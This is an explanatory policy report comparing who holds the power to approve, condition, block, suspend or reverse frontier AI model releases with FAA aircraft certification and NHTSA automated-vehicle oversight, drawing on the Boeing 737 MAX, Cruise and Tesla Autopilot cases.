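# The limits of regulator oversight of AI release decisions

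## What is a release decision, and what does it mean to hold it?

An AI release decision is the choice of whether to make an AI model or system available outside the company that built it and, if so, when, to whom and on what terms. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a model that is good at repairing software may also help an attacker break into it. In most countries the developer makes this choice. Public authorities can ask questions, give advice, impose fines and, in some cases, order a company to stop. Other industries divide this power differently. An aircraft manufacturer needs a government agency's approval before putting a new design into service, while an American car maker can start selling once it declares that its own product meets the rules.

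Solaiman wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the organisations developing generative AI systems largely determine how to release them, and she found no standards body that could settle what a responsible release looks like. This was still roughly true for the United States in December 2026, but the US government had by then intervened in at least two releases. The common premise that developers have the final say therefore needs to be checked separately for each power.

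### The stages of release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for release decisions as settling whether, how and under what conditions a developer makes a system available. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls "open" versus "closed" a false dichotomy, because a developer can choose among many arrangements in between. In practice, a frontier model passes through some or all of five stages: use inside the company, access for trusted partners, paid access, general access, and open weights.

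Internal use comes first and is not yet a release. The company's own staff use the model, often to build the next one, and outsiders see little of this. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. They add that far less is known about how companies decide on this step than about how they decide on public releases, and that some researchers suspect companies may largely lack internal rules for it.

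Next the developer may admit a few trusted partners, such as security firms or selected customers. Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. General access opens the model to anyone with an account, typically as a chatbot. Throughout these stages the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, stay on servers under the developer's control, so the developer can close an account, cap requests, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

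Releasing a model's weights openly differs from other kinds of release because the developer cannot reverse it. Once the developer posts the files, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. Solaiman notes that downloaded models are hard to track for misuse and that their users can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters. Large models spread more slowly because they need hardware that most people do not own. A developer may publish the weights but keep the training data private, or publish everything, including source code and documentation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* ties the precise benefits and risks to the combination of components that the developer makes public.

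Developers can also spread one release over months. Solaiman describes two examples from OpenAI. The company released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms between the steps. Its image generator DALL·E 2 went from a hosted website to an API after seven months. Solaiman also describes a staged release that failed. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Publishing weights is irreversible, so the company could no longer choose when to do it.

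A hosted release is therefore reversible only while the weights stay secure, and only in the sense that the developer can cut off access. The developer can't undo what people have already done with the model. A customer who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the developer closes the account.

### Six decision rights

"The final decision" is shorthand for at least six powers. Proposing a release means putting a particular model forward for a particular stage of access. Approving it means giving the permission it needs to go ahead. Attaching conditions means limiting that permission, for example to vetted customers or to a version with certain filters switched on. Blocking stops a release before it happens. Suspending temporarily halts a release that has already happened, and reversing ends it, whether the product is withdrawn permanently or recalled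 for correction.

A developer with no regulator above it holds all six, but different parties can easily hold different ones, as happened in the United States in 2026. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order relied on export control law, which governs what foreigners may receive and does not restrict sales to Americans. Yet Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government thus held a right to suspend access for one group of users, and the company complied by suspending access for everyone. About three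 weeks later the Department of Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

The government was less forceful with OpenAI, asking it to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. Such a request can work as a condition in practice, even though the developer keeps the legal right to set conditions.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows the same pattern. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, a stage well ahead of any public launch. Developers can also choose those partners together with the government. Under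 section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials may look at the model and discuss it with the developer, but the order gives them no power to block its release.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would move some of the rights to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before initial release and again after substantial modifications. *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an article in the trade publication MeriTalk, reports that the review would last 30 days with a possible 30-day extension, and that deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed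 the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill would therefore give the NSA a right to attach conditions to a release and a right to block it until the review deadline.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that splits the right to block between the Department of Commerce and the courts. The department could ask for a halt, but only a federal judge could order one, and only for a near-term risk of very large harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law firm Baker Botts describes the draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes giving regulators much more power by having them, instead of developers, administer the tiers that determine who gets which level of access.

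An auditor or regulator can oversee a company's models without having the right to decide whether they are released. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) describes an accord between the White House and six technology companies. Each company is to have its own staff and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of 2026, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. The auditor may find a great deal, but none of the milestones in that report gives it a vote on whether a model is released.

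### Control before release and control after it

Regulators have established terms for the ways of dividing these rights. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on, for instance by releasing it. Their model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may enter the US market. Aviation's version is type certification, in which the regulator finds that a design, such as a new aircraft model, meets the safety rules. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and may sell it without the regulator's prior approval.

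Delegation blurs the line between the two, because the regulator keeps the formal right to approve but lets the regulated company's employees make some of the findings on its behalf. A recall, finally, corrects or withdraws a product that customers already have, whether an authority orders it or the maker decides on its own.

Approval regulation combines testing with a veto, and each supports the other. A firm that needs approval will run the tests the regulator wants, in the way the regulator wants them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that it will also tend to test more than it would for its own purposes, since the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm does. A company with further products in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. A government can require tests without holding a veto, as the United States did in 2023. Executive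 Order 14110 required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on approval.

Lawyers and economists call control before release *ex ante* and control after it *ex post*. Most regimes use both. The FDA reviews the results of clinical trials before it lets a drug onto the market. Afterwards it can demand further studies, change the label, track reports of side effects and remove the drug from sale. Proposals for AI are similar. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes that risk assessments determine whether and how a developer deploys a model, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted deployment to none. It also recommends that developers repeat the assessment when they learn something significant about a model already in use.

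How well *ex post* control works depends on how a model is released. It is potentially very strong for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw the model from every user at once, which no maker of physical goods can do. Once the weights are openly released, *ex post* control is close to worthless, so any control has to come before then. A regime that lets companies release first and corrects them later therefore suits hosted AI far better than downloadable AI, even when the underlying model is the same.

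The table shows who holds each right in three US regimes. FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, and NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety. The AI row covers federal powers as of December 2026.

| | Propose | Approve | Attach conditions | Block | Suspend | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (new design) | Manufacturer | FAA, with some findings delegated to company staff | FAA | FAA, by withholding the certificate | FAA, by grounding the aircraft | FAA, by revoking the certificate |
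| US cars | Maker | Maker, by self-certification | Maker, within NHTSA's general standards | Maker; NHTSA has no veto before sale | Maker; dealers may not sell new cars with an unrepaired recall defect | Maker, by voluntary recall, or NHTSA, by ordering one |
| Frontier AI | Developer | Developer | Developer; government by request | Developer; no general federal veto | Developer; Commerce Department for foreign nationals' access, through export controls | Developer while it hosts the model; nobody once the weights are public |

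An aircraft maker's only exclusive right is to propose a release. A car maker decides alone until the first sale, after which a regulator can overrule it. American frontier AI developers hold most of the decision, more than aircraft or car makers do. The exceptions rest on requests and on a law that Congress wrote for other purposes, and it is uncertain how much they limit the developers' control.

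### Why a developer's choice can differ from society's

Who holds these rights matters more because a developer has reasons to weigh a release differently than the public would. The company that releases a model gains revenue, investment and a lead over competitors. If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no part in the decision. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, cite them as a reason for guardrails on AI development. Some of the harm comes back to the developer through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, but not all of it, because victims often cannot trace an injury to a particular model and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Competition makes the problem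 worse because a developer that waits another month for more tests bears the losses from the delay itself, while the added safety mostly benefits other people.

A developer may also withhold a model that the public would be better off having, because users can gain far more from a model than they pay for it and the company may fear a scandal. Solaiman also worries about power, since restricted access leaves a few wealthy firms to decide who may use and study the most capable systems. The gap between private and public interest is therefore a reason to scrutinize the developer's decision, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator would decide better.

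Much of the disagreement is about who sets the acceptable level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI developers each write their own thresholds and apply them differently. They note that in US aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to design to it.

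## How do aviation regulators control what enters service?

FAA guidance sets the acceptable odds of a failure that would destroy an airliner at roughly one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so test flights alone can't show that an aircraft meets this standard. US certification relies heavily on evidence about the design itself, which the manufacturer produces and the FAA, or someone acting for it, accepts or rejects. The FAA can veto any new design, but it depends on the manufacturer for most of what it knows about that design.

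### From application to grounding

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer starts by briefing the agency on the planned aircraft and applying for a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory. The FAA assigns a project manager, works out how many of its staff the project needs and makes a first assessment of the risks.

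The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. The manufacturer can argue for alternatives, but the FAA decides. If a design has a feature the existing rules were not written for, the agency can write special conditions for it, grant an exemption, or accept that a different solution is just as safe. Officials and company engineers work through these questions in issue papers, which record the problem, each side's position and the FAA's answer. A new version of an existing aircraft usually needs only an amended type certificate, and the manufacturer can often keep to older rules for the parts it does not change.

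For each rule, the manufacturer writes a plan for showing compliance. The manufacturer might fire a dead bird at a windscreen, calculate the stress on a wing and then bend a real one, or run a simulation. The FAA judges whether the proposed method would show compliance and agrees on what counts as a pass. The agreed method is called the means of compliance.

The company does most of the testing. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, because testing a different aircraft would not show that the design meets the rules. The agency must also authorise the official flight tests before they start. The FAA, or someone to whom it has delegated the authority, then examines the evidence for each rule. A conclusion that the design meets the rule is called a finding of compliance.

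Under section 21.20 of the federal aviation regulations, an applicant for a type certificate must show compliance with every applicable requirement and certify in writing that it has done so. The FAA holds a final board meeting and issues the certificate. It separately audits the factory before granting the production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

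The FAA's powers continue after an aircraft enters service. Manufacturers must report certain failures, and the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to inspect an aircraft, repair it, or change how they fly it. The agency can also ground an entire model.

### Why company employees make FAA findings

The FAA delegates findings to a manufacturer through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It chooses which findings to delegate and can take them back. The manufacturer pays the employees who make these findings, so they depend on the company whose work they check. Auditors paid by AI developers have a similar conflict of interest.

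The FAA relies on delegation partly because it lacks the staff to do all the work itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that taking all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Another reason is that the engineers who know most about a new flight computer usually work for the company that built it. Delegation also spares manufacturers long waits for a government engineer. In 2017, the year the FAA certified the 737 MAX, *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* set out a path for gradually reducing the agency's direct involvement in applicants' compliance work.

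### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017 the FAA granted Boeing an amended type certificate for the first model in the 737 MAX family. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Airlines already employed thousands of 737 pilots, and Boeing wanted them to move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it.

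The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engines produced extra lift, which made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

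If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down. The pilots could correct this with switches on the control column, but the software then reset and could push the nose down again. The FAA later listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues in its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. At first the software worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees, without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to know understood the change. The main technical review of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It found that information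 about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

Some of the gaps were deliberate, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who held delegated FAA authority agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, though pilots were usually assumed to react within four. He judged the result catastrophic, and Boeing did not share it with the FAA. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out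 of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that the software now worked at low speed.

Delegation made these gaps harder to notice. As the project went on, the FAA delegated more approvals to Boeing's ODA, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. According to Insurance Journal's (2019) summary of the technical review, the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. AIN (2019), an aviation news service, reported that the reviewers also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The House committee cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with delegated authority perceived such pressure.

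On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews what to do if the stabiliser moved on its own. An FAA analysis the following month estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

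China was the first country to ground the MAX, and many other countries followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. By then the FAA had more reason to act than most, because it had its own estimate of further crashes. The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once for each event. Pilots now had to train in a simulator. China did not allow the aircraft back until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

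### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act kept delegation but changed its terms. Applicants must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and can face civil penalties for knowingly withholding it. The FAA must approve the individual employees who will act for it inside an ODA, and the company's managers may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also review the assumptions underlying new or unusual features on which safety depends before it delegates the finding of compliance. The Act also requires airliner makers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards.

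These rules mostly concern an aircraft's design, but the next serious failure came from manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* reports that investigators linked the failure to missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. The approved design included the bolts, so closer review of the design would not have prevented the failure.

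The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. The limit had little direct effect at first, because output fell well below it in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing passed a further review for a rate of 47 in May 2026, and that an FAA spokesperson said the agency supported the increase.

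Accounts differ on whether a formal cap still exists. The Spokesman-Review described output as capped at 42 in late May, but the consultancy AirInsight (2026) writes that the FAA lifted the cap in March and began judging Boeing's performance instead. FAA inspectors reviewed the lines before both increases. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that slow wing production was the immediate constraint by September 2026. Some delegation is also returning, since AirInsight writes that the FAA began early in the year to let Boeing handle more of the airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft.

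A production cap lets a regulator slow a company down without banning its product. The closest equivalent for a hosted AI model would be a limit on how many customers the developer may add before the next review.

### How much the veto is worth

The FAA's veto works when the agency knows what to look for. The MAX-7, the smallest 737 MAX, went through almost a decade of review before the FAA certified it on 3 August 2026. Boeing first had to update the flight-control software and crew alerts, and redesign the engine anti-ice system so that it would not overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. The FAA's *Statement on Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX-7* (2026) ties these changes to the 2020 Act and to recommendations by accident investigators. The agency also did or directly reviewed significant parts of the work on flight controls and human factors. A voluntary review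 would have had much less influence over a company with customers waiting for the aircraft.

Aviation's safety record is another argument for this system. US airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Certification explains only part of this record, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and independent accident investigation also contribute. Its effect is also hard to isolate, because no comparable modern airline industry operates without certification.

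But the FAA had the same legal power in 2017, and it approved the MAX without understanding MCAS. The experts on the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the trouble came from extensive delegation combined with the FAA's poor awareness of the system and limited involvement. They did not conclude that extensive delegation is unsafe in itself. They believed that if the agency's engineers had known in detail how MCAS used the stabiliser, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, which would probably have exposed the danger. On this view, the FAA had enough legal power but lacked the information and staff to use it well. A veto helps officials get information, but they can't ask about a change they have never heard of, and the duty to disclose in the 2020 Act still depends on the company complying.

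Thorough review also takes time, and regulators still face pressure to shorten it. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would speed up type certification for electric air taxis and similar aircraft. One of its provisions would make the FAA set out publicly how it intends to handle issue papers better. Faster answers would help applicants, but less scrutiny would weaken the step that might have caught MCAS.

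### When the applicant doesn't know either

People at Boeing knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. Software that learns from data creates a different problem, because even its developer may be unable to explain why it works or when it will fail.

Conventional aircraft software has to follow a standard called DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers derive requirements for each system from what the aircraft must do, then derive requirements for each piece of software, and then write the code. They must trace the code back to a requirement and show that tests cover it. The rigour required depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety).

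Neural networks break this chain because their behaviour comes from their weights, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement, as the FAA explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024. The usual check on whether tests are thorough is also of little use. For ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests run, and code that never runs is a warning sign. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), by engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, points out that a single test of a neural network can score 100%, because every input runs through the whole network. Failures are harder to analyse too because, as the FAA accepts, some abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance. Certification therefore depends more on testing, which cannot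 by itself establish one-in-a-billion odds.

The FAA starts with small cases. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A learned system can go through assurance before use, and every updated version has to go through it again. In 2024, the agency expected its work on learning systems to remain basic research for more than three years. It thought agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

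Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which the FAA agreed to a method of compliance for a compact neural network, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function sits at level D. Collins documented the network's design and operating conditions, the source of its training data, the training process, and test results that showed its accuracy. The FAA and Collins then recorded in an issue paper how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The agreement shows that the FAA can fit a neural network into its process for a task where a mistake has minor consequences.

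The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun with general guidance centred on learning assurance, which means finding and correcting errors in the data and the training process as well as in the finished software. An applicant must show that its data cover the intended operating conditions, test the model on separate data, and give a measurable bound on how well the model's performance carries over to new inputs. It must also explain the outputs well enough for the people who use or inspect the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude levels A and B and accept only models trained offline on labelled examples. A company can't claim a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system.

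EASA's rules were still proposals in autumn 2026. The agency published a first set in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June the agency released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations where the human may not be present. EASA (2026) announced the draft as the last of its planned concept papers on AI, and the consultation on it ran until 12 August.

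The industry's own draft standard is similarly cautious. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324*, by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two aviation standards bodies, describe a draft that covers only fixed models trained on labelled data, up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE has listed 31 December 2026. In its roadmap, the FAA planned to publish papers in early 2026 setting out stable policy on particular uses of machine learning, but it gave no date for broader advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies.

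These methods all assume a bounded task. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking an applicant what its system is for, what the limits of its operating conditions are and what it should not be used for. Collins could answer these questions about its altitude adviser. The developer of a frontier model can list forbidden uses, but customers choose most of the tasks after release, so neither the developer nor a regulator can check in advance whether the test data represent those tasks.

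## How do car regulators control automated driving?

Makers of American cars certify their own vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. They attach a label to each vehicle certifying that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). They must take reasonable care in reaching that conclusion, and NHTSA can penalise a false certificate. But the agency usually sees the evidence only if it asks for it, and by then the car is on the road.

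Tesla took this route with the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the purpose is to examine the process and data Tesla relied on, including the extent to which the company had decided that some standards do not apply to such a car. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA decides which rules apply before an aircraft enters service.

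### NHTSA's powers after the sale

NHTSA controls driving software mainly through its authority over defects. If a car has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker must notify owners and fix it free of charge, even if the car meets every standard. The agency can therefore act against defective software without a software standard, but it needs evidence of a problem, which mostly comes from use on public roads.

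NHTSA gets some of that evidence from drivers' complaints. Since 2021, it has also required companies, under a standing order, to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. It kept the order in 2025 but scaled it back, and Automotive Dive reports that companies now have five days to report certain kinds of serious crashes.

NHTSA normally starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation to check whether there may be a defect. If it finds enough to suggest that the problem is real and significant, it moves to an engineering analysis, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. It can then request a recall and, if the maker refuses, order one, which the maker can fight in court. This seldom happens, because makers usually file a recall themselves. The agency has limited staff and laid off 4% of its employees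 in early 2025, though it said the cuts would not hurt its Tesla investigations.

### What the standards leave out

The federal standards cover brakes, lights, mirrors, seat belts and how well a car protects people in a crash. They were written for cars with human drivers, and none measures whether software can drive safely in traffic. The closest is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which tests a few kinds of imminent collision. The law requires each standard to be objective, so that different testers would get the same result, which is hard to achieve for a task as open-ended as crossing a busy junction.

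NHTSA has only begun work on the first performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a package of measures from mid-2026, includes a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. If the consortium runs its full term, the standards are unlikely before 2029.

Most of what NHTSA has changed so far makes deployment easier. Its automated-vehicle framework, announced in April 2025, has three principles: the safety of vehicles already operating on public roads, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. The agency chose to start with standards that make little sense without a driver, such as those on gear-shift positions and windscreen defrosting. By mid-2026 it had proposed changes to several of these and announced plans to revise others, including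 the standards on mirrors and on controls and displays. It was also preparing to update its technical guidance for developers for the first time since 2017.

Until those revisions are complete, a maker whose vehicle breaks a standard can apply for an exemption. This is one of the few areas where NHTSA works like an approval regulator. It must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption fits one of four grounds in the statute and serves the public interest, and it can attach conditions. In 2025 the agency simplified this process and opened a second exemption programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to cars built in the United States, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. In the 2026 package it let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under oversight that NHTSA can adjust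 as the technology changes.

Zoox's vehicle, like the Cybercab, has no steering wheel. Zoox asked for permission and got it with a cap and conditions, while Tesla certified its own car and faced questions afterwards. Only missing equipment, therefore, brings an American robotaxi before a federal regulator in advance, and a car with a steering wheel and untested driving software needs no exemption. Congress may change this. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes several bills that would create a federal framework for automated vehicles and reform the exemption process.

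### California's permits and the Cruise crash

The states decide who may drive on their roads, and some have extended this power to software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. California holds an approval power that the federal government lacks. Texas passed a law in 2025 that also requires state authorisation for commercial driverless cars, but the state relies largely on companies' own statements that they meet the conditions.

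California used its power against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in the autumn of 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over to the kerb, as it would after a minor collision. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

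Cruise met officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. The company's representatives planned to show a video of the crash without explaining it, but a poor internet connection disrupted the playback in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

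On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city too. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind.

The fines came later and were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had by then spent on Cruise. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission in 2024. That September it accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and closer reporting duties for at least two years. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not run its business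 in San Francisco without them. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, while NHTSA took almost a year to impose its penalty. A regulator that has granted permission can withdraw it quickly, even while the technical cause is in dispute, but NHTSA has to build a case against a company that never needed its permission. However, the DMV had approved Cruise's driverless cars without finding the fault, and it needed the full video before it could act. Its power therefore depended on information from the company, as the FAA's did with the 737 MAX.

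### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance package, steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system on SAE International's automation scale, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. Unlike Cruise's robotaxis, which had no driver to supervise them, Autopilot depends on the driver as well as the software for safety, which made the defect harder to define.

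NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of these crashes the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of the 211, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more. Among 135 incidents with a usable record of the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

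Many of these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and called Tesla an industry outlier. It also said the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the car too much.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, but filed the recall anyway. No car had to go to a workshop, because Tesla sent out a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

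By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of these cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a dealer visit rarely come close to that rate, because many owners never bring their cars in. But the figure only measures installation, and an installed update may do little to keep drivers watching the road.

Within months, on 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy worked, after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also records that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency wanted to know why Tesla had released further updates on related problems outside the recall. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began, according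 to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

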